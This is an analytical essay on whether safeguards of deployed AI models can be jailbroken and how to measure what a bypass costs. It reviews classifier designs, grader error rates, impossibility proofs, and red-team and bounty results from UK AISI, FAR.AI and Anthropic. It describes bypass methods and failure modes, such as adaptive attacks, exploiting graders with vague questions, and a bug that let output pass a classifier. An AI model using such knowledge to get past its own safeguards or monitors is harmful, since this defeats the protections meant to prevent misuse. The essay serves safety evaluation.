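# Jailbreaking deployed AI models: whether safeguards can be bypassed and what a bypass costs

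## What the safeguards are and what counts as a bypass

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to large language models, programs that write text in reply to a user's request. Some replies could help a person do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A safeguard is any measure the companies take to prevent those replies, including training the model to decline, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring and closing accounts. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the help anyway. Testing can show whether a jailbreak exists and how much effort it takes to find and use, but the usual way of scoring tests tends not to separate these two questions.

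### One request through a deployed model

A deployed model is one that people reach through a company's service. Its developer trains it on curated examples to refuse requests for harmful help, such as ways to make a dangerous bacterium harder to treat. This refusal training changes the model itself and adds little to the cost of each reply, but the model still fails to refuse some harmful requests. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI runs on its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%.

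Developers therefore surround the model with classifiers, separate and usually smaller systems that check an exchange and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output as it appeared. After testers found attacks whose outputs looked harmless without the input, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, introduced a classifier that reads the two together. In the final system, a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers the model computes internally as it writes, screens every exchange with almost no extra computation. About 5.5% of traffic scored high enough to go on to a larger classifier, and the system then used a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. During a month's trial on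 real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version.

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 are broadly similar. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biological, chemical and cyber content. In the two larger models, a second classifier monitors internal signals and can pause a reply partway. A separate reasoning model then releases or withholds the reply.

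According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead. Users can turn this switching off, and the conversation then pauses so they can edit the message and retry. Anthropic also bills users for some requests that it blocks before any output, including biology requests, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks.

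Developers choose how readily a classifier triggers, and they change this over time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, including harmless questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related handovers to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Even so, a robustness figure from before such an update describes a somewhat different product from the one sold afterwards.

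Some safeguards monitor an account across many exchanges. OpenAI runs automated systems that look across conversations for patterns that a single exchange would not reveal. A suspicious pattern can lead to a manual review and then to suspension or a ban. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Academic work tends to omit this kind of monitoring. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts defences into five types by the stage at which they act: input filters, standing instructions to the model, further training, intervention while the model writes, and output filters. None of these types involves tracking who sends requests or how often.

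Almost all of these safeguards depend on the company running the model. If a developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, finds that basic techniques can then cheaply remove trained refusals. Users can also disable the surrounding classifiers, and the developer cannot patch weaknesses in copies it doesn't host. The institute sees early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of the training data can stop a model from learning the dangerous skill, but says it is unclear how targeted and effective this can be in practice. A bypass is therefore almost always possible for models with downloadable weights, and the harder questions about cost concern hosted models.

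### Jailbreaks, success rates and the word "universal"

Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak formally. Start with a harmful request $P$ that the model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker turns it into a different prompt, $T(P)$, and a judge compares the model's response with the request. The jailbreak succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Judge}(M(T(P)),\, P) = \text{true}.$$

The judge works from the original request because the altered prompt may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

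The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sets out two common ways to count when a tester makes several attempts per request. The tester can average over all the attempts, or count a request as answered if any one attempt succeeds. An attack that works exactly once in ten tries on each of 100 requests scores 10% by the first method and 100% by the second, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

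It also matters whether an attack is static or adaptive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls an attack static if its content is fixed in advance, even if a language model helped to write it or a scripted follow-up message comes after the first reply. An attack is adaptive, or "dynamic" in the paper's terms, if a person or program revises it in response to the target's replies. FAR.AI tested only static attacks because adaptive ones cost too much to run across thousands of combinations, so a good result does not show that a model can resist adaptive attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported almost no failures.

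A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology. It matters more than one that works only on an isolated request, because a person attempting something difficult will probably need many answers. Testers disagree about how much a jailbreak must do to count as universal.

| Tester | How many requests | How good the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues (FAR.AI) | At least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain | Compliant, relevant, and containing at least half the harmful elements on a checklist |
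| UK AI Security Institute | A range of requests, with no stated share | Accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards |
| Cunningham and colleagues (Anthropic) | All eight test questions | At least half the checklist score of a model without safeguards |

FAR.AI judges a jailbreak mainly by how many requests it works on, while the UK institute judges it mainly by the quality of the answers. A jailbreak that drew detailed but often mistaken answers to 60 of the 72 requests would meet FAR.AI's standard but not the institute's. One that restored full accuracy on only half of the requests would fail FAR.AI's standard, and the institute's published definition doesn't make clear whether it would pass there.

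Anthropic has described universal jailbreaks in different ways, and the choice can change whether a finding counts as one. Cunningham and colleagues define the term as success on a majority of target questions, but their main claim, that nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system, uses the stricter test of all eight. Testers did find what the paper calls a "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that answers more than five of the eight questions at the required level of detail. Six of eight is 75%, so the attack could have counted as universal under the share FAR.AI requires, though FAR.AI used different questions and graders. Anthropic's Fable 5 announcement describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if the safeguards were absent.

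### Who decides that an attack worked

Large tests produce far more responses than people can read, so other language models usually grade them. FAR.AI uses three automated graders. One scores how fully the response complies, another scores whether it addresses the attacker's actual goal, and the third measures what fraction of a prepared list of harmful elements it contains. A response counts as a success only if it reaches 0.75 on each of the first two scales and 0.5 on the checklist.

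To check the automated grader, five members of FAR.AI's red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) labelled 600 responses by hand. A second person labelled a fifth of the sample, and the two sets of labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.80. The grader matched the human verdict on 89% of responses. It labelled 8 of the 354 non-jailbreaks as jailbreaks, a false-positive rate of 2.3%, and missed 58 of the 246 jailbreaks, a false-negative rate of 23.6%. These figures were calculated after reviewers took a second, blind look at the 84 responses on which the grader and human had disagreed. Before that, the error rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. Because the reviewers did not re-examine the responses on which the grader and human had agreed, the second look could raise the grader's measured accuracy but not lower it.

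FAR.AI's counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and this may matter a good deal in biology, where the grader missed 20 of 60 real jailbreaks. If such misses were spread evenly across requests, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. They are evidently not spread evenly, because FAR.AI recorded ten universal biological jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3. But the misses still weaken its finding of none against the newer Grok 4.5.

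All the real jailbreaks in the labelled sample came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The grader's miss rates on these two models were nearly the same (23.0% and 24.7%), which supports comparing them with each other. The 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful jailbreaks, so the grader's miss rate on better-defended models is unknown.

Other graders err in the opposite direction and count failed attacks as jailbreaks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that these false positives raise the reported success rate. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight grading methods on one dataset. A specially trained classifier did better than general-purpose language models but had a precision of only 53%, so nearly half the responses it marked as jailbreaks were not. The choice of grader can also reverse which model appears easier to break. In an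 example that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) takes from earlier work, a rule-based grader gave one attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave 64% and 36%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that reported rates can depend more on the grader than on the attack, although its experiments used only small models.

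Accurate grading would still not show whether the answer was any good. FAR.AI's labellers required enough specific detail for a subject expert to check, but no expert checked it, and Timm and colleagues say they did not assess accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute similarly warns about its own results that a model's compliance does not show that the information is correct or that a novice could use it. Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse, which is another reason not to treat a count of compliant answers as a count of useful ones.

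### Whether it can be done, and at what price

Ehghaghi and colleagues imagine two models that are asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a success rate of 100%, although the second model took ten times the effort (assuming every attempt takes the same effort).

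Bypass feasibility is whether some jailbreak exists that a stated attacker could find. Bypass cost is the time, skill, computation or money that this attacker must spend to get a working one. For an attacker with ten attempts, a bypass of either model is feasible and only the cost differs. With five attempts to spend, the attacker can break the first model and not the second, so a claim about feasibility is incomplete until it specifies the attacker's means. Ehghaghi and colleagues make the dependence explicit by writing risk as a function of the budget $\lambda$, the number of attempts allowed:

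$$\hat R(\lambda) = \frac{\text{trials that succeed within } \lambda \text{ attempts}}{\text{all trials}}.$$

In the example, the first model's risk is 100% from the first attempt onward, while the second's is zero through the ninth attempt and 100% from the tenth. A conventional test reports the risk at only one number of attempts, and at ten attempts both models get the same result. The test doesn't measure how much effort it takes to break each model. In computer security, the computational effort an adversary needs to break a system has long been called the work factor.

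The cost of a jailbreak has two parts. Discovery cost is what it takes to find the jailbreak once, and cost per use is what each later request takes. A universal jailbreak may take days of expert work to find but almost no effort to reuse, and anyone the finder shares it with avoids the discovery cost. When testers give up without finding a jailbreak, they have measured only a lower bound on the discovery cost, called a censored estimate. FAR.AI reports such bounds in dollars for the models it failed to break.

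On a hosted service, the number of attempts also understates the effort a bypass takes. Each refused attempt gives the company another chance to notice the user through account monitoring, so after nine refusals the user may need a new account to make a tenth attempt.

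## Does a bypass always exist?

People who say that every AI model has a jailbreak may mean one of three things. The weakest claim is that some input would get past the safeguards, whether or not anyone ever finds it. A stronger claim is that an attacker with a given level of skill and access has a way of finding such an input. The strongest is that this attacker also has the resources to carry out the search.

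A bypass can exist and still be impractical to find, as with a password. Some string of characters opens the account, but if that string is 20 random letters and digits, an attacker testing a billion guesses a second would need about ten billion billion years, on average, to find it. Jailbreaks are probably easier to find, because many different inputs may work and a model's replies can give an attacker hints. Still, a proof that a jailbreak exists has little practical use for a developer or an attacker unless it also establishes a limit on how long the search would take.

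### Vassilev's proof

One such proof comes from Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev treats a model's guardrails as a finite set of rules and concludes that some prompts will always evade them. NIST announced the result as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt.

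The argument represents the guardrails as a checker, $C(T, p)$, which accepts a statement $T$ only if $p$ is a valid proof of it. Vassilev first assumes an ideal system that takes prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.

For a number $n$ and a blocked prompt $x$, consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$". Only finitely many algorithms have length $n$ or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. An algorithm could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found a prompt for which the checker verifies the statement, and print that prompt. Only the number $n$ changes the length of this algorithm, and writing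 $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so for large $n$ the algorithm is shorter than $n$. But this contradicts the statement the checker has just verified about the prompt it prints. So for large $n$, the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

Vassilev concludes from this theorem, in a single sentence, that jailbreaks exist, but that doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about how short a program can be and still produce $x$, not about whether $x$ is harmful, and a filter can block $x$ without proving or disproving that statement. In fact, the proof takes $x$ from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem also holds for a filter that refuses every prompt, and no jailbreak gets past that filter. Vassilev's conclusion may be true of useful systems, but it needs a different argument.

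Vassilev gives a second, even weaker version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length. A program only slightly longer than a prompt can always print that prompt, so once $n$ is large enough the statement is false for every prompt that fits. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker accepts no proof, but the statement is false, so the checker hasn't missed a truth.

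Neither version limits how much searching an attacker may need to do. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a working prompt, and that a new rule may stop prompts that worked before. He hopes defenders can make the search too resource-intensive for attackers, but he doesn't derive this from the theorem.

### What a perfect filter would need

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study guards, which are programs that see the prompt and the output and either block the output or let it through. A guard is exact if it blocks every output that a policy forbids and passes all others. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine for every possible output whether it breaks the policy.

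Some policies are decidable. For example, a guard can enforce a list of banned phrases exactly by searching the text for them. A ban on programs that would ever carry out a harmful action is undecidable, because no algorithm can predict what every program will eventually do. Under an undecidable policy, any guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

The theorem therefore rules out a guard that blocks everything harmful and nothing harmless. A safe guard is still possible, because a guard can always block more than it should, as Anthropic's biology filter did when Claude Fable 5 launched.

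Even this limited result assumes that a model's replies can be any length. If replies have a maximum length, the set of forbidden replies is finite, so an exact guard exists in principle, although nobody may know how to build it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows something similar for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. A time limit makes every rule about an agent's behaviour decidable, but a checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole time limit on some plans. An exact guard might therefore exist but be too slow to use.

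An infinite number of possible errors is also compatible with a tiny error rate on ordinary traffic. That would be reassuring if requests arrived at random, but attackers choose theirs. Amer and colleagues write the expected loss from one use of a model as at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda,$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the user is an attacker, $\sigma$ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ is the smallest loss such an output causes. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker and half of attackers succeed, then one use in 20,000 ends in a harmful answer, however accurate the guard is for everyone else. The theorem supplies none of these numbers. Amer and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't determine how likely an attack is to succeed or what it costs.

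### A limit on the length of the prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from a statistical picture of how a language model chooses its words, and they do obtain a number. They treat the model $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved part $P_-$ and a well-behaved part $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the badly behaved part before the user types anything (it is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the previous formula). The framework also scores every sentence from $-1$ to $+1$ for the behaviour in question, such as politeness.

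The main theorem needs three assumptions. The weight $\alpha$ must be greater than zero, so training has made the bad behaviour rare without removing it. The badly behaved part must have an average score of $\gamma$ or lower, with $\gamma$ negative, whatever the prompt. The two parts must also remain distinguishable, which means that each further sentence typical of $P_-$ must add, on average, more than a fixed amount $\beta$ of evidence that the text comes from $P_-$ rather than $P_+$. Wolf and colleagues measure this evidence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the sentence's probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$.

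A prompt $s$ changes the balance between the two parts. The log odds that the model continues in the manner of $P_-$ become

$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

The first term is strongly negative in a well-trained model. The second grows by more than $\beta$ per sentence, on average, if the prompt consists of text typical of $P_-$, and eventually it outweighs the first. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of length

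$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any positive $\epsilon$.

Their experiments on Meta's LLaMA models suggest values of 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of about one to seven sentences, even though the bad behaviour starts with a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add less than one and a half sentences when $\beta$ is 5. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times higher in a model with safety training than in the same model without it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training may have made bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

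Some defences make the user write a longer jailbreak prompt but don't prevent the jailbreak. If the developer puts standing instructions before the user's text, the required prompt length grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence of good behaviour, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. If the developer generates $n$ replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt needs only $(\log n)/\beta$ more sentences.

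A short prompt can still be hard to find, because even a vocabulary of a thousand words allows $10^{300}$ sequences of a hundred words. Wolf and colleagues avoid this search by sampling their prompt directly from $P_-$, and they prove that such prompts work with high probability. Users of a hosted model have no access to $P_-$. The researchers had none either, since nobody knows a natural way to extract it, and they trained a substitute instead. The substitute shifted the behaviour of a Llama 2 chat model, so an attacker might not need the real component. But the theorem doesn't bound how much searching an attacker without a good substitute would have to do.

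The proof also covers less than a deployed model, because it concerns a model with fixed weights that always replies, whereas a classifier can block the reply. The experiments measured traits such as agreeableness one sentence at a time, but a person seeking help with a weapon needs long, accurate technical answers. The theorem wouldn't apply if the model had never learned the dangerous material, because $\alpha$ would then be zero. For refusal training alone, though, Wolf and colleagues give a better reason than Vassilev does to expect that a jailbreak exists.

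### What testers have found

Testing can show that someone could find a jailbreak, which a proof that one exists does not show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The systems came from leading companies that had asked for the attacks, and some had several layers of safeguards.

This is strong evidence that skilled attackers with the institute's resources could break the leading systems of the time. It is weaker evidence about amateurs, who would probably take far longer, and about systems the institute has not tested. The report also doesn't give the number of systems whose safeguards the institute attacked. Its figure of more than 30 models covers all of the institute's research, including tests of what models can do.

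The institute found little sign that more capable models are naturally harder to fool, so greater capability alone may not end the record. Models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks from a public competition ($R^2 = 0.097$). The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences. If so, the record up to 2025 partly reflects how little effort some developers had made, and greater effort could change it.

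Findings since then have mostly added to the record of successful bypasses. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later that year it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder's news article *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took only hours to find a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The finding therefore applies to the version AISI attacked, and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed whether the updates worked.

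As of late November 2026, AISI had listed no newer survey of safeguards on its blog, so its December 2025 statement was still its latest general statement on them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, reports no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. One may still exist, but FAR.AI estimates that finding it would cost an attacker using FAR.AI's tools more than $14,000.

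*GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security vendor Penligent, reports a very different result. According to the post, OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, states that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. This account is second-hand, and the institute's blog has no post on the subject, so it deserves less weight than a first-hand report. If it is accurate, the two tests compare as follows.

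| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute, according to Penligent |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Automated, using attacks fixed in advance | Jailbreaks developed during testing, some within hours |
| Domains | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber | Cyber |
| Timing | Results published on 29 July | Rounds of testing before launch |
| Result | No universal jailbreak found | Universal jailbreaks found in every round, which kept working through long tasks using tools |

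These results are consistent with each other. A tester who adapts to the model's replies may find a jailbreak that no fixed list contains. According to Penligent, OpenAI also reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks the institute reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a system that those attacks no longer broke. Both explanations could be true, and no published evidence distinguishes between them. Someone would have to run both kinds of search on the same version with the same safeguards on to tell them apart.

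Holding the version fixed would take some care. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that the exact configuration of its safeguards varies between models. It released a new version of Sol in August, while some of its products kept the July version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the new version has the same set of safeguards. But part of any model's resistance comes from its own training, so a test of the July version doesn't settle how well the August version would resist jailbreaks.

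OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. The dates of this search and the institute's tests are not public, and the search may have found the same weaknesses or others, so it is unclear whether the institute's testers found in hours something the search had missed. OpenAI doesn't claim that no jailbreak remains. It plans to keep searching while the model is in use, and it says that no single safeguard is enough against determined or adaptive misuse.

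FAR.AI's result on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that an attacker relying on FAR.AI's fixed attacks would probably not find a universal jailbreak cheaply. It gives little reason to think that a skilled person working by hand would also fail. FAR.AI makes much the same point, and adds that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some of the models it tested.

### What a failed search can establish

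Some simple statistics show how little "none found" can exclude. Suppose a tester draws $N$ attacks at random from a large pool and all of them fail. If a share $p$ of the pool would have worked, the chance of this happening is

$$(1-p)^N,$$

which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/N$. After a thousand failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool work. If the pool contains a million attacks, as many as 3,000 of them might still succeed. And the calculation covers only attacks in the pool. FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back and left out adaptive ones, so its sample was not a random draw from everything an attacker might try.

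The security researcher Cormac Herley argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no number of failed attacks shows that it is secure. Likewise, no experiment can refute the claim that every model has a jailbreak, because a believer can always reply that the testers should have looked longer. Developers and testers can make refutable claims by stating the attacker, the domain, the version and the budget. For example, another team could disprove the claim "No universal jailbreak for less than $14,000 with these tools" by finding one for less.

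A mathematical proof can show that software is secure without relying on failed attacks, and engineers already use such proofs on ordinary software, but a proof protects only what it covers. *The HACMS program*, an article on using such proofs to remove exploitable bugs, describes tests of CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a formal proof of correctness. Testers found bugs in a part of CompCert outside the proof and in the proof's assumptions about the hardware. They found none in its middle section after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there.

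A comparable guarantee is possible for some safeguards on AI agents. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, provided it observes every action before it happens and can stop it. Under those conditions, a ban on deleting certain files, for example, would have no bypass. The guarantee doesn't extend to a model that answers questions about biology, because a person would carry out the harmful action later, where the monitor can't observe it.

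## Cost measured in expert time and bounties

Evaluators can measure the cost of a bypass by giving skilled testers a model and counting the hours until they find a universal jailbreak. A company can also offer a bounty, a cash reward for anyone who reports a jailbreak, and see whether anyone claims it. The UK AI Security Institute has published figures on tester hours, and Anthropic has published figures on both tester hours and bounties. These figures depend heavily on who was searching and why they stopped.

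### How long the UK institute's experts needed

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

The two times measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the first model using a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent discovering it. The expert had to develop a new jailbreak for the second model. This is an improvement, because an attacker could no longer use a method found online. But it doesn't show that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder, which would require knowing how long a new attack on the first model would have taken.

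Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives two further comparisons. Davies leads the institute's red team.

| Comparison | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |

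The last row means that the cost of bypassing a single model's safeguards varies with the type of request. Developers build some classifiers to catch only one category of request, and the institute suggests that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Davies thinks this explains why public evidence on jailbreaks looks contradictory. A developer can truthfully report strong defences against biological misuse while people on social media post offensive output from the same model soon after its release.

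Davies credits the 40-fold change in expert time to companies' investment in classifiers and training. He describes the effect of greater capability, the weak link with GPQA scores mentioned earlier, as positive but small by comparison. This comparison is loose because the GPQA link comes from the success rates of attacks collected in a public competition, while the 40-fold figure comes from expert hours on two models. Greater capability can even help an attacker, since a capable model may understand a language that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

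The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The Decoder also gives six hours for the institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, so the two reports almost certainly describe the same test.

The six-hour figure doesn't show whether defences had improved, because the figures available for comparison involve different models and kinds of request. It is slightly less than the institute's seven hours for biological misuse in the earlier test, which would suggest no improvement, but 36 times the 10 minutes that Davies gives for non-biological requests to one model, which would suggest a large one. Measuring a trend would require testing the same category of request on successive models.

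Figures for later models are less precise. Penligent's second-hand account of GPT-5.6 gives the time only as "within hours" and adds that the institute expected further testing to turn up similar methods. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra cannot be converted into hours, because a model that refuses nearly every attack in a fixed set might still be bypassed in an afternoon with a new one.

### Anthropic's first bounty test

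Anthropic's tests involved many more people. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company recruited attackers for a bounty programme run with HackerOne, which specialises in such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had tried to jailbreak models before. About 183 took an active part, which the paper defines as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times.

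The participants attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers. They had to find one method that would make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As in Anthropic's later tests, an answer counted if it scored at least half as high on a checklist as an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, scaled to the number of questions answered.

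The researchers had to estimate how long everyone had worked. They divided the period into blocks of equal length and counted the blocks in which each participant sent at least one query. They then chose the block length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Their headline claim of "over 3,000" hours uses the bottom of that interval. They warn that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

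None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Even these scores probably overstate the danger, because in many of the best reports participants exploited the grader. They asked a vaguer, harmless-looking question and got a long answer that happened to contain the expected keywords.

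One report did appear to answer everything. The researchers traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after a classifier had flagged the output. They didn't count it because the classifier had worked, so the test found no universal jailbreak of the classifiers. Excluding the report is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker could apparently have used the bug to get around them.

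The prototype was also far too strict to sell, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, which refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone and took 23.7% more computation to run. In automated tests, this version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Anthropic's announcement distinguishes the two versions because the bounty hunters spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, while only automated attacks had tested the later version.

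### Four systems in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues later used the same approach to compare four systems, this time with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The first system had separate input and output classifiers, like the 2025 prototype, and the second had the single combined classifier. The third system first screened traffic with a classifier that needed less compute, and the fourth, the production system, used the probe for this screening instead. High-risk vulnerabilities are again attacks that answer more than five of the eight questions.

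| System | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight questions | Reported time to find | Computation (first system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours (average of the 4) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (the one that answered all eight) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours (average of the 5) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
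| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system needs about a twenty-eighth of the first system's computation and refuses fewer harmless requests. It is less clear how much harder the production system is to break.

Testers found four universal jailbreaks of the system in the first row, even though it was built on the same plan as the 2025 prototype, which had withstood thousands of hours of testing. The most obvious reason is that this system was less strict. It refused fewer than 0.1% of requests, while the prototype refused 44%. It also used smaller classifiers, and its testers faced fewer questions and could earn more.

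Persistence may matter as well. The 4,720 hours spent on the first test average about 26 for each of the 183 active participants. The people who broke the later system reported an average of 27 hours, so a typical participant in the first test may have stopped at about the point where the later ones succeeded. The total is also not equivalent to one person working for thousands of hours, because most participants started from the beginning.

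The reported times also leave out the hours spent by people who failed. The person who found the production system's one high-risk vulnerability reported 30 hours of work, but testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system in total. Someone hiring testers to find another such flaw should expect to pay for closer to 1,736 hours, though someone as skilled or lucky as the finder would need only 30.

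If every hour of testing had the same chance of producing a universal jailbreak, then finding none in 1,736 hours would show, with 95% confidence, that testers find fewer than one per 580 hours or so on average. This uses the earlier rule for failed searches, with hours in place of attacks. The same calculation for the 2025 prototype gives about 1,600 hours, or 1,100 using the bottom of the estimated range. Assuming an equal chance every hour is a generous simplification, though, because testers differ in skill and learn as they go.

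Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare the systems by vulnerabilities per thousand queries, since the amount of testing varied. On this measure, the production system did best, with 0.005 compared with 0.019 for the first system. But the first figure rests on a single discovery. Testers of the first system found one universal jailbreak for about every 174,000 queries. Had the production system been exactly as weak, they would have expected to find 1.14 in 198,000 queries, and the chance of finding none would have been

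$$e^{-1.14} \approx 0.32.$$

The main result for the production system was that nobody found a universal jailbreak. There would therefore have been about a one in three chance of this result even if the new design had been no improvement. The chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability would have been about 12%. Both calculations treat queries as independent attempts, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

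The evidence is better that the newer designs as a group are stronger than the first system. Testers found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three newer designs, less than half the rate for the first system. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction less than 5% of the time. Anthropic had also made the later tests harder for the systems to withstand by giving participants sample questions with their checklists and raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks. The newer designs are therefore probably harder to break than the first, but the data don't show that the production system is harder to break than the two-stage system before it.

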